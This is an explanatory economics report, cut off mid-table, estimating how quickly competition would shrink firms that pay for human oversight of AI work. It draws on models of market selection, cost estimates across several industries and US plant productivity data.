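# How Fast Market Selection Would Eliminate Firms That Keep Costly Human Oversight

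## How competition could eliminate human oversight

Market selection is the process by which competition causes firms with lower costs to grow and firms with higher costs to shrink, sell out or close. Economists have argued since the 1950s over whether it forces businesses to be efficient. More recently, some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have used it to argue that competition could eliminate human oversight. Firms that give work to AI systems can also pay people to review, approve, monitor or stop that work. A firm's oversight cost is what it spends on those people, including the cost of the delay they cause. A rival without that cost can charge less or grow faster. On this view, the rival ends up with the market, and people lose their say over a large part of the economy without anyone having decided that they should.

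### The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the prediction part of a larger theory. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to run, which gives them an incentive to keep people fed, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people matters more than anyone notices, because nobody has seen an economy without it. If machines remove the need, the systems can drift away from what people want even if no AI system ever rebels.

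In the economic part of their theory, Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and the use of resources. Competition will therefore press firms to hand over authority as well as routine tasks, and a company that keeps strict human oversight will probably be at a significant disadvantage, possibly a ruinous one. They write, "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." Firms also have other incentives to replace people with AI. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers of people also pay taxes and follow labour rules that have few equivalents for AI. And firms that expect to automate a job stop training people to do it, which would presumably make oversight more expensive over time, since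 fewer people would know the work well enough to check it.

The conclusion about oversight needs four things to be true together:

- Oversight costs money. Reviewers draw salaries, and work that waits for a person earns nothing while it waits.
- The firm does not recover the cost. Reviewers also catch mistakes, and some customers may pay more for work that a person has checked. If those gains cover the salaries, the firm has no disadvantage.
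- Rivals avoid the cost. If a law or an insurer demands the same oversight from every seller, prices rise across the industry and each seller keeps roughly its old place.
- The difference in cost takes away the firm's customers or capital quickly enough to matter.

Each of these claims can fail while the others hold. Kulveit and colleagues argue that rivals will be able to avoid the cost, because companies that grow rich on AI will use the money to influence governments and so weaken the rules that would have made every firm bear it. Their passage on competitive pressure gives no rate, only the word "eventually", which could mean four years or eighty. Four years is barely enough time for a legislature to pass a law and bring it into force, while over eighty years the technology, the law and the firm will all have changed several times. This report tests the claim about speed against industries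 in which some producers bore a cost that others escaped.

Oversight can also disappear without any firm closing, because a firm that is falling behind its competitors can dismiss its reviewers. US airlines similarly stopped carrying flight engineers and stayed in business. Kulveit and colleagues raise another possibility, that people keep their jobs but can no longer follow work that has become too fast, large and complex. A firm in that position still pays the full cost of oversight but gets little benefit, so it has even more reason to stop paying.

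### Alchian, Friedman and Winter

The claim that competition removes costly habits is much older than AI. In the 1940s, critics of economic theory complained that real managers do not calculate the way textbooks describe. Alchian (1950) replied in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that managers need not calculate. Firms that happen to make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, so an economist who knows the conditions for survival can predict which kinds of firm will become common.

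In one of his examples, wages rise and every businessman surveyed says he will not change the size of his workforce. Firms that already use little labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than the rest, so they are more likely to survive. Over time the average firm uses less labour, although no manager has changed anything. The argument about oversight is the same, with reviewers in place of labour.

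Alchian attached conditions to the selection argument that later versions tend to omit. A firm has to beat only its actual competitors, not an ideal one, so a firm with costly oversight is safe as long as its rivals are equally slow. He also wrote that different firms will become dominant if the new conditions last "very long". Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, so a practice can spread or vanish without any firm closing. He also warned against reading too much into survival. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins, each pair stopping once the players drew level, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years of eight-hour days. Similarly, if a handful of firms that kept their reviewers were still in business decades later, that would prove little unless we knew how many had started.

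Milton Friedman gave the idea its strong form in 1953. He argued that a business that acts as a profit-maximiser would, whether from habit or by chance, gains the resources to expand, while one that acts otherwise loses resources and survives only on money from outside. Economists could therefore treat all firms as if they maximised profit. Alchian's claim was much milder, according to *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), an introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*. He claimed only that relatively better firms would win. Stephen Enke had made a claim similar to Friedman's in 1951, but with a restriction. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes him as saying that the reasoning holds where firms actively compete and fails where each is a small isolated monopoly.

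Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what would have to be true for selection to produce the behaviour that Friedman took for granted, and found that it would take demanding conditions. Winter (2008), in *Competition and Selection*, stressed how strong the assumptions are in theorems that conclude a firm must maximise profit to survive, and regarded the models as a basis for criticising standard theory. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, built the best-known models of this kind. Firms in these models fund growth from the profit they keep in the business, so the most profitable firms grow fastest and come to dominate. Blume and Easley note in their survey that this result depends on prices staying fixed and every firm being able to use the same technology. Nelson and Winter recognised that the growth of the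 most profitable firms itself changes market conditions, which may change how firms rank by profitability.

One later objection concerns risk. According to Blume and Easley, Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that the rules that give a firm the best chance of long-term survival differ from those that maximise its expected profit. Owners who maximise expected profit take out everything above a certain reserve as dividends, and sooner or later a run of losses exhausts the reserve. If so, a firm whose reviewers prevent rare, very large losses could earn less in an average year and still outlive its rivals.

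The other objection is that selection may work too slowly for Friedman's reasoning, which requires that the firms we observe are already the survivors. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes simulations by Carroll and Harrison (1994) in which competing organisations took a very long time to reach a steady state, and the weaker strategy often survived if it had become established enough early on. The simulations covered only one kind of competition, so they don't settle what would happen among software firms or hospitals. They do show that the stronger type can win eventually in a model without that result being useful as a forecast.

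### The cost handicap

A firm's cost handicap is the amount by which its cost per unit of output exceeds that of its rivals. If the firm spends *c* on each unit and a typical rival spends *c*₀, the handicap is

h = c / c₀ − 1

Suppose rivals process a loan application for $100, and one lender works the same way but adds $5 of a reviewer's time. Its handicap is 5 per cent. If the reviewer prevents errors that would have cost $2 per application, the handicap falls to 3 per cent. If the reviewer instead wrongly overrules the system, adding $4 to the cost of each application, the handicap rises to 9 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues seem to have the last kind of loss in mind, since they stress the quality and speed of AI decisions more than salaries.

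The handicap is a comparison of total costs, so it can stay small even when spending on a minor item rises sharply. If reviewers account for 3 per cent of a firm's costs, doubling its spending on them raises its cost per unit by only 3 per cent.

Studies of productivity mostly measure gaps in log points, where one log point is a difference of 0.01 in natural logarithms. Small gaps are nearly the same in log points as in per cent. A 5 per cent handicap is 4.9 log points, a 20 per cent handicap is 18.2 and a 50 per cent handicap is 40.5. If two firms pay the same prices for their inputs and one has unit costs 5 per cent higher, its output per unit of input is 4.9 log points lower. What economists know about unproductive firms can therefore be used to forecast what will happen to firms with costly oversight.

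Two standard models turn a handicap into a loss of market share, and they give very different forecasts.

### A firm that keeps shrinking

Replicator dynamics is an equation that economists borrowed from evolutionary biology. In the general form given by Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, the yearly change in a firm's market share equals its previous year's share multiplied by an increasing function of the gap between its productivity and the industry average. Firms gain share when their productivity is above the average and lose share when it is below.

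The simplest version makes the function a straight line through zero. Its slope, *b*, is the responsiveness, the number of percentage points of yearly growth that go with each log point of productivity. With a responsiveness of 0.5, a firm that is 10 log points less productive than a rival grows 5 percentage points a year more slowly. That difference is the growth gap, *g*. When one compares two firms the industry average cancels out, which leaves

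g = b × h

with the handicap *h* now in log points. If both terms stay constant, the handicapped firm's size relative to its rival after *t* years, starting from 1, is

S(t) = exp(−g t)

The half-life is the time at which S reaches one half, so exp(−g t) = 0.5 and

half-life = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g

The half-life is 69 years if the growth gap is 1 percentage point a year, 14 years if it is 5 points, and 3.5 years if it is 20 points.

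The formula can also be solved for the responsiveness needed for a given handicap to halve a firm's size in a given time. The table lists these values, which help in judging the claim that oversight will disappear within a few years.

| Cost handicap (log points) | Responsiveness needed to halve the firm in 5 years | In 10 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.46 |
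| 10 | 1.4 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Economists have measured responsiveness among US manufacturing plants, and the answer for oversight depends heavily on where their figure falls in this table.

The decline is in relative size. In a market that grows by 3 per cent a year, a firm with a growth gap of 1 point still expands by about 2 per cent, and its managers may not notice that anything is wrong. The curve never reaches zero, and a firm needs more than three half-lives to fall to a tenth of its starting relative size. In practice, it closes or is sold at some point during the decline.

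The usual justification for the equation is reinvestment. The firm with lower costs earns more on each sale, puts the profit into new capacity, and does the same the next year from a larger base. The outcome then also depends on how much the owners reinvest. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, proved that survival in such a model depends on the return on capital multiplied by the owner's discount factor, a number below one that measures patience. In their worked examples, owners reinvest exactly that fraction of revenue. Suppose a firm without oversight turns each dollar into $1.10 and its owner reinvests 93 per cent, while a firm with oversight turns each dollar into $1.08 and its owner reinvests 95 per cent. Capital grows by 2.3 per cent a year in the first and 2.6 per cent in the second, so the firm with oversight eventually takes over the market.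 Patient owners can therefore sustain a small handicap indefinitely, though they would struggle to sustain one of 20 per cent.

### A firm that loses share once

The other model starts from buyers. Each firm sells a somewhat different product, and some customers prefer it even at a higher price. A single number, σ (sigma), measures how readily buyers switch: when one seller's price rises by 1 per cent relative to the others, the quantity it sells falls by about σ per cent. In the standard version each firm sets its price at a fixed multiple of its unit cost, σ/(σ − 1). A firm with a handicap *h* therefore charges 1 + h times what its rivals charge, and sells (1 + h)^−σ times as many units. Multiplying price by quantity gives its sales relative to a rival's:

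relative sales = (1 + h)^−(σ − 1)

The formula does not include time, so the firm loses some customers when the handicap arises and keeps the rest. With σ = 5, a value chosen for illustration, a 5 per cent handicap reduces the firm's sales by about 18 per cent, and a 20 per cent handicap reduces them by about 52 per cent.

| Cost handicap | Sales lost if σ = 3 | If σ = 5 | If σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
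| 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 5% | 9% | 18% | 36% |
| 20% | 31% | 52% | 81% |
| 50% | 56% | 80% | 97% |

Whether the smaller firm can stay open depends on its fixed costs, such as rent and product development. The pricing rule leaves every firm 1/σ of its sales to cover them, which is 20 per cent when σ is 5. A firm with a 5 per cent handicap has 82 per cent as much to put towards fixed costs as a rival. If its fixed costs are below that amount, it can carry on indefinitely as a slightly smaller company. Otherwise it loses money from the first year and will close once its reserves run out or its lenders stop supporting it. British care homes faced a similar threshold when a rise in wages exceeded their margins.

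### Whether a small handicap is ever fatal

With constant responsiveness, a firm with any cost handicap eventually loses all its sales, though this takes longer with a 1 per cent handicap than with a 20 per cent one. With differentiated products, a 1 per cent handicap reduces sales by a few per cent, and the loss stops there. When oversight is cheap, the argument that competition would eliminate it depends on something like the first model. If the second is nearer the truth, cheap oversight can last as long as buyers see some difference between sellers, and only expensive oversight is in danger.

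In Blume and Easley's theory, a less efficient firm can either disappear or survive. If two firms make the same product from the same inputs and have equally patient owners, but one has an inferior technology, that firm's share of capital falls towards zero unless the market stops producing the conditions in which its technology is inferior. If each firm is the only producer of its good, neither can disappear, however badly its owner runs it, because the price of a vanishing good would rise without limit and make the firm profitable again. Most real sellers fall between these cases, and the theory states Enke's earlier restriction about isolated monopolies more exactly. Elimination is also possible in the second model, where products become interchangeable as σ grows and, in the limit, a firm with any handicap loses every customer.

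Watching handicapped firms for a few years may not show which model is right, because the early years can look the same under both. Suppose σ is 5, a firm takes on a 5 per cent handicap, and the customers it loses leave evenly over ten years because their contracts have to expire first. Its sales then fall by about 2 per cent a year relative to its rivals'. Fitting the first model to that decade would give a half-life of about 35 years and predict that the firm would be at 38 per cent of its rivals' size after fifty years, when it would actually still be at 82 per cent.

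A better test is whether a firm's growth depends more on the level of its productivity or on changes in it. If handicapped firms keep shrinking, a firm that has been behind for twenty years should still be losing share today, whereas if they lose share once, only a firm that has recently fallen behind should be. Dosi and colleagues compared the two effects in some 36,000 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2000 and 2007. Changes in relative productivity influenced sales growth more than levels did, which favours the model in which firms lose share once. But both effects were weak, and sales growth may raise measured productivity rather than the reverse, since a factory that wins more orders spreads its staff over more output.

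Both models have so far treated the handicap as constant, but *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to doubt that. If AI systems keep improving while human reviewers do not, the cost of waiting for a person grows each year relative to everything else the firm does. If the handicap starts at zero and rises by 2 log points a year, the firm in the first model, with a responsiveness of 0.5, halves in about 12 years, compared with 69 years under a constant handicap of 2 log points. In the second model, the firm's relative sales no longer settle at a floor. With σ = 5, they fall by about 8 per cent a year for as long as the handicap keeps growing, and halve in roughly nine years. A handicap that keeps growing therefore eliminates the firm in either model, even though the firm could survive a small constant handicap if products differ.

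Buyers may also become more sensitive to price. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to delegate the choice of suppliers to AI, and consumers to rely on it for recommendations. An automated buyer that compares every offer on price would presumably switch more readily than a purchasing manager with a familiar supplier. If this raised σ from 5 to 10, the sales lost to a 5 per cent handicap would double from 18 to 36 per cent, even if the reviewers' cost stayed the same.

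## What human oversight costs a firm

The examples so far assumed a handicap of 5 or 20 per cent. The real figure depends on how a firm pays for oversight. It may pay a reviewer for each decision, employ a fixed compliance staff, leave finished work waiting for approval, or turn down business that nobody can check.

### How each form of oversight enters unit cost

The cost of reviewers who check individual items is the easiest to estimate. *ACEM* (2026), a method for costing software projects that use AI agents, multiplies the number of checks per task by the hours per check and the reviewer's hourly cost, including benefits and overheads. Two 15-minute checks at $100 an hour cost $50. The method then adds the labour needed to repair rejected work. If reviewers reject a fifth of the outputs and each repair takes an hour at the same rate, repairs add an average of $20 per task. Only the $50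 clearly belongs in the handicap. A rival without reviewers also saves the $20, but it sends the faulty fifth to its customers, which may cost it more or less than the repairs.

A fixed compliance staff costs the same however much the firm sells. If an officer who keeps the records and can switch the system off costs $200,000 a year, that adds 10 per cent to the costs of a firm that otherwise spends $2 million and 0.1 per cent to those of one that spends $200 million. This is why rules that require such staff tend to favour large firms.

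Delay costs very little when it only ties up money. If $1,000 of finished work waits 20 hours for approval and the firm borrows at 10 per cent a year, the wait costs 23 cents. Delay matters much more when each step must wait for approval of the one before. At Meta, the median code change waited 2.5 hours for review, according to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025). An agent that needs ten minutes for each of five steps finishes in 50 minutes if nobody checks it. If each step then waits 2.5 hours for review, the job takes more than 13 hours. The firm can give the agent other work in the meantime, so its own costs barely rise, but a customer who needs the result today will buy elsewhere. If customers would accept the slower service only at a 3 per cent discount, the delay works like a 3 per cent handicap.

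Turning down business raises unit cost because the firm spreads its fixed costs over fewer sales. If fixed costs make up 40 per cent of unit cost and the firm declines a tenth of its orders, unit cost rises by 4.4 per cent. If it declines half, unit cost rises by 40 per cent.

Together these give

c = a + n t w + F/Q + d

where *a* is the cost per unit of everything except oversight, *n* is the number of checks per unit, *t* the hours per check, *w* the reviewer's hourly cost, *F* the yearly cost of compliance staff, *Q* the units sold in a year and *d* the cost of delay per unit. Declining work lowers *Q*, and it also raises *a* wherever *a* includes rent or other fixed costs. If oversight makes up a share *s* of a firm's total cost and its rivals have none, the handicap is s/(1 − s). A share of 10 per cent means a handicap of 11 per cent, and a share of one half means 100 per cent.

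### Reviewing code that AI writes

Software offers the best evidence, because firms have long had engineers check each other's work and keep records of it. An engineer submits a pull request, a proposed change to a program, and a colleague approves it or asks for corrections. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company had roughly met the goal, and AI had written about 90 per cent of its pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

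The company did not pay for twice as much human review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. So the company cut its human oversight in under a year, and this happened without a rival driving it out of business.

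He et al. did not measure reviewers' hours or pay, so a cost estimate needs figures from elsewhere. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites 3.2 hours of review a week per developer at Google, which is 8 per cent of a 40-hour week, and the 100 respondents in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) reported a median of about three hours. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) gives 10 to 15 per cent but cites what appears to be the same Google study, so 8 per cent seems safer.

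Assume that an engineer costs $200,000 a year and uses $856 of AI tools a month, which was the company's average spending on its main coding tool in April 2026. Assume also that 3.2 hours of review was enough before AI, and that keeping the old standard with twice as many pull requests takes 6.4. The handicap against a rival with no human review is then:

| | 3.2 hours a week | 6.4 hours a week |
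|---|---|---|
| Review cost per engineer per month | $1,330 | $2,670 |
| Share of engineering cost | 7.6% | 15% |
| Handicap of a contract developer (engineering is 70% of its costs) | 5.6% | 12% |
| Handicap of a software product company (engineering is 25% of its costs) | 1.9% | 4.0% |

The assumed salary has little effect on the estimate, since the same people write and review code. At $100,000 a year, the 7.6 per cent becomes 7.3. The estimate depends much more on the hours spent reviewing, and 6.4 may be too low. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines over the period, and AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to approval. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, 38 per cent of developers said that reviewing AI-written code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on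 Software Engineering* (2026), reviewing was the only one of six development tasks on which participants reported spending more time with AI assistants than before.

But the handicap depends on what rivals do, and few have abolished human review. A product company might keep the old standard while its competitors behave like the company that He and colleagues studied. If review time falls in proportion to the share of pull requests that a person looks at, the competitors save about a quarter of it, and the strict company's handicap is 0.9 per cent. If nearly all the time goes into reviews with written comments, they save almost half, and the handicap is 1.8 per cent. The strict company would also be slower. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the slowest tenth of pull requests that still got substantive review took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

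### Customer service with human escalation

When an AI system answers customers, it passes some conversations to people. Oversight is the human time spent on conversations that the system could have finished alone. Most escalations don't count as oversight, because the system can't solve the problem and a rival would also have to hand it to a person or lose the customer.

This example uses assumed numbers. Software and overheads cost $1.50 per conversation. A person costs $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on each escalated conversation, so an escalation costs $5. Every firm escalates the 20 per cent of conversations that its system can't handle, which brings the average cost to $2.50. One firm also has a person approve refunds and cancellations, which come up in a tenth of conversations and take six minutes each. This adds 30 cents per conversation, which is 11 per cent of the firm's total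 unit cost and a handicap of 12 per cent relative to the $2.50 average. Another firm instead lets any customer ask for a person, which raises its escalations from 20 to 40 per cent. This adds $1 per conversation, which is 29 per cent of its total unit cost and a handicap of 40 per cent.

A company that sells customer service to others would bear that entire cost handicap. A retailer that spends 3 per cent of its budget on customer service would have a handicap of only 0.4 to 1.2 per cent, and it might earn the money back from customers who dislike talking to machines.

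### Driverless taxis

A firm that keeps a safety driver in each automated taxi, ready to take over, still pays for the labour that automation was supposed to save. Suppose a driverless taxi costs $25 an hour to run, including the vehicle, energy, cleaning and insurance, and the safety driver costs another $35. Oversight is then 58 per cent of the total cost, and the taxi costs 140 per cent more to run than one without a safety driver.

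Remote staff cost much less because one person can watch several cars. If each person watches ten cars, the cost is $3.50 per car-hour, or 12 per cent of the total, and the handicap against a rival with no remote staff is 14 per cent. If each person watches fifty, the cost is 70 cents and the handicap is about 3 per cent. Rivals are unlikely to do without remote staff entirely, because someone has to respond when a car stops in the middle of a junction. Realistically, a careful operator with ten cars per person would compete with a rival with fifty, and its handicap would be 11 per cent unless the regulator set the same ratio for everyone.

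### The European Commission's estimate

The European Commission estimated the cost of human oversight in its 2021 impact assessment for the proposed AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It put the time that a user of a high-risk system spends on oversight at roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. For a firm with €10 million of other costs, overseeing one such system would raise its costs by less than 0.1 per cent.

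That figure covers only light supervision. At €50 an hour, it pays for 100 to 160 hours a year, or two to three hours a week. In that time, a lender with 20,000 applications a year could spend less than half a minute on each. The estimate therefore fits a firm where someone monitors a system and steps in occasionally. A firm that reviews every decision would pay many times more. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the duties for high-risk systems, so firms can put off the expense.

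### A model in which checking stays expensive

All these figures are snapshots, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the balance will keep moving against human checking. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) They rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate and give each task two costs:

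cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

In the formula for automation, *i* is the task's difficulty and *K* combines computing power with the knowledge AI systems can draw on. In the formula for verification, *w* is the reviewer's wage, *t* is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, and *S* is the reviewer's experience.

A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the wage, and has a person check it when checking costs less than a fixed budget. Doubling *K* halves the cost of automating every task but doesn't change the cost of checking. With a wage of 1, firms automate 40 per cent of tasks when *K* is 0.4 and all of them when *K* reaches 1. So as *K* grows, more tasks become cheap enough to automate but remain too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues call these tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone". A firm that insists on checking has to decline this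 work, which its rivals can take, so the cost of declined business also grows with *K*.

Automation can also raise the cost of verifying by reducing people's experience. In the model, people gain experience through hands-on work or simulated practice, and it decays at a constant rate. If automation halves the hands-on work and there is no simulated practice, experience eventually halves too, and the cost of verifying doubles.

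Catalini and colleagues do not estimate any of these relationships from data. They choose the formulas, take the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given, and draw their curves with illustrative values. Their treatment of time is also debatable. Because the cost of verifying rises with *t*, a venture investment that takes eight years to prove itself costs far more to verify than a program that either runs or fails at once, even if the investor spends only an afternoon on it. They justify this by arguing that the reviewer is answerable for the result throughout those years. This is a real risk, but it is not a salary, and a rival that skips the check faces the same eight years of uncertainty. The rival therefore avoids less of the cost than the formula suggests.

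The best evidence for the model comes from the company that He and colleagues studied, where output grew twice as fast as the supply of reviewers. But the company then had AI do most of the reviewing, and the cost of AI review falls as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues expect AI review to fail because an AI reviewer shares blind spots with the AI it checks. They add a penalty for shared errors to the model, but its size is also assumed.

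Monperrus takes the opposite view. He argues that agents can already do everything a human code reviewer does, and at lower cost, and he proposes using several independent agents to reduce shared errors. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for code where the law requires a named person to answer for it. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which gives him some support, but they warn that this measure misses outages and gradual decay. If he is right about routine work, a firm that insists on human reviewers has a disadvantage that grows as everything else gets cheaper. But its rivals may be accumulating hidden losses that will eventually raise their costs, as Catalini and colleagues argue.

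### When oversight pays for itself

A $5 check on each item breaks even if one item in 200 contains an error that would cost the firm $2,000 and the reviewer catches half of these errors. If the reviewer catches more, the firm has lower costs than a rival without oversight.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works out how much review is worth buying. Let *a* now stand for the share of actions that an agent takes without review, *r* for the cost of reviewing one action and *e* for the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Harm rises with *a*, because mistakes build on earlier mistakes that nobody caught, and β measures how strongly. The cost per action is

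T(a) = (1 − a) r + a e (1 + βa)

If e is larger than r, reviewing everything is cheapest. If e is smaller, the cheapest share of actions for the agent to take alone is a = (r − e)/(2βe), or all of them if this formula gives more than 1. With r = $1, e = $0.30 and β = 1.5, the agent should act alone 78 per cent of the time. This costs 73 cents per action, against 75 cents for no review and $1 for complete review. Compared with a rival that reviews nothing, a firm that reviews about a fifth of actions therefore has slightly lower costs, while a firm that reviews everything has costs a third higher.

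This result holds only if the firm itself pays for the harm. If the harm falls on strangers who can't sue, the firm that reviews a fifth of actions spends 22 cents on each action and its rival spends nothing. Oversight can therefore be an advantage in an industry with strict liability and a handicap in one without it.

The cost of checking also rises faster than its thoroughness. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) distinguishes a quick look, which catches obvious errors, from recomputing the result or consulting an expert. In one of its example formulas, a complete check costs 2.4 times as much as a half-complete one. Firms that want oversight to pay for itself should therefore prefer many quick looks and a few deep checks. Meta seems to be moving in that direction. Its developers submitted 51 per cent more changes a month than a year earlier, and *Automating Low-Risk Code Review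 at Meta* (2026) describes a process that lets routine changes through with little human involvement and sends riskier ones to people.

Oversight can also attract customers. Catalini and colleagues think that once AI makes ordinary output cheap, firms will compete on whether buyers can trust it, and some will charge for guaranteeing results. This forecast is not based on sales figures. Lower insurance premiums could also offset the cost of oversight, but probably matter less. If liability cover makes up 1 per cent of a firm's costs and the insurer halves the premium for supervised systems, the firm saves 0.5 per cent of its costs. That would more than cover supervision at roughly the cost the Commission estimates, but only an eighth of a 4 per cent cost handicap.

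All these gains depend on reviewers catching problems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who approve an agent's requests all day stop paying attention, and that relying on AI weakens the skills they need to judge its work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment. Some of those changes were presumably fine, but a firm whose reviewers approve everything pays their salaries without preventing any losses.

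### Plausible ranges by type of work

The ranges below leave out prevented losses, insurance savings and higher prices, so for firms with competent reviewers they are closer to upper bounds than to best estimates. The software rows combine reported review hours with assumed budgets. The rows for customer service and taxis rest entirely on the assumptions given above. The last row assumes that AI handles an insurance claim for $2 in total and an adjuster spends ten minutes on it at $60 an hour.

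| Type of work | Rival's oversight | Handicap |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with €10 million of other costs and one part-time overseer | None | Under 0.1% |
| Retailer with supervised AI customer service | Escalates only what its AI can't solve | 0.4–1.2% |
| Software product company, full human review | Light human review | 1–2% |
| Software product company, full human review | No human review | 2–4% |
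| Contract software developer, full human review | No human review | 6–12% |
| Driverless taxis, ten cars per remote worker | Fifty cars per remote worker | 11% |
| Customer service contractor | Escalates only what its AI can't solve | 12–40% |
| Taxis with safety drivers | Nobody watching | 140% |
| Claims that AI handles and a person approves one by one | None | 500% |

The losses that oversight prevents could plausibly cancel a cost handicap of 1 or 2 per cent, and could cancel one of 10 per cent in work where mistakes are expensive. They could cancel the 500 per cent handicap only if an unchecked claim lost the insurer more than $10 on average. That is possible for large claims but not for $50 claims, and an insurer would do better to approve small claims automatically.

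## US manufacturing plants: how fast less productive producers shrink

Factories differ greatly from software teams and insurers' claims desks, but they offer the best evidence on what happens to high-cost producers in a market. For decades the US Census Bureau has asked factories what they sell and what they spend on labour, materials, energy and machinery, and it can track each plant until the plant closes. Economists can therefore compare the productivity of two plants in the same industry and check how much each has grown a year later. This gives an estimate of responsiveness, which is used to convert a cost handicap into a half-life.

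### The spread of productivity within an industry

The closest measure to a cost handicap is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined. Cunningham, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersion in Dispersion*, calculate it for each plant as

ln TFP = ln Q − α_K ln K − α_L ln L − α_M ln M − α_E ln E

where *Q* is output, *K* capital, *L* hours of work, *M* materials and *E* energy, and each α is that input's share of costs in the industry. A 5 per cent handicap lowers a plant's TFP by 4.9 log points.

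The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) and the Census Bureau publish the spread of total factor productivity (TFP) among plants in 86 manufacturing industries. They compare the plant at the 75th percentile of each industry with the plant at the 25th. In 2021 the gap averaged 53 log points, up from 46 in 1987, so the better plant produced about 1.7 times as much from the same inputs. Among makers of vehicle bodies and trailers, the better plant was only 1.3 times as productive in 2021. Among beverage makers it was 1.8 times as productive, down from 3.3 times in 2000.

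The logarithm of productivity is roughly normally distributed, so one can estimate how far a handicap would lower a plant's productivity rank in its industry. The table starts with a plant at the median.

| Cost handicap | In log points | Share of plants still behind it, average industry | Vehicle bodies and trailers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 49% | 48% |
| 5% | 4.9 | 45% | 40% |
| 20% | 18.2 | 32% | 18% |
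| 50% | 40.5 | 15% | 2% |

A 5 per cent handicap is therefore hard to see among the ordinary differences between plants. A good plant could survive even a 20 per cent handicap, since one a quarter of the way down from the top of an average industry would still be ahead of 58 per cent of its rivals. A taxi with a safety driver has a 140 per cent handicap, and a plant in the middle of its industry with costs that high would fall behind about 99 per cent of the others.

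Similar figures for shops appeared in September 2025, covering 27 retail industries in every fifth year from 1987 to 2017 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity in the Retail Trade Sector*, 2025). But the Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)* lists only output per hour of work for retail, not TFP. A shop that replaces cashiers with machines sells more per hour of work even if the machines cost as much as the cashiers did, so the retail figures are hard to compare with a cost handicap. In manufacturing, where both measures exist, the gap in output per hour is much wider than the gap in TFP, at 95 log points in 2021.

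Cunningham and colleagues list several possible reasons why less productive plants survive. Profits may rise less than proportionally as a firm grows, which stops the best firm from taking over its industry. Hiring, firing and installing machinery are costly, so firms adjust slowly. Regulation and barriers to entry or exit can also protect weak producers. But plants also keep moving up and down the productivity ranking, so a wide spread does not prove that selection is slow. A typical plant keeps only 60 to 70 per cent of its lead or lag from one year to the next. For the standard deviation of productivity to stay at about 40 log points, each year's new gains and losses must have a standard deviation of roughly 30 log points, about six times the size of a 5 per cent handicap.

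### The growth gap between better and worse plants

In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2018), Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues examined why US businesses had been creating and destroying fewer jobs, especially since 2000. Either differences in productivity had narrowed, which would give firms less reason to expand or cut back, or firms had begun to react less to those differences. To find out which, they measured how strongly firms reacted over three decades.

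They used about 2 million yearly observations of manufacturing plants between 1981 and 2010. For each one they calculated the plant's TFP relative to the average of its industry in that year, and then its employment growth over the following year:

growth = (E₁ − E₀) / ((E₁ + E₀)/2)

*E₀* is employment in March of the first year and *E₁* is employment in March of the next. A plant that closes has a growth rate of −200 per cent, so the measure includes closures as well as shrinkage. Decker and colleagues then estimated how growth depends on relative TFP, holding constant the year, the state, local unemployment, and the size of the plant and its firm. They let this relationship change over time and differ between young firms (less than five years old) and mature ones.

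The reported result is the growth gap between an average plant and one that is one standard deviation more productive. The calculation uses a standard deviation of 40 log points in high-tech manufacturing, which includes computers, drugs and aircraft, and 37 in the rest of manufacturing. The brackets show the responsiveness, which is the growth gap divided by the standard deviation.

| Plants | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
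|---|---|---|---|
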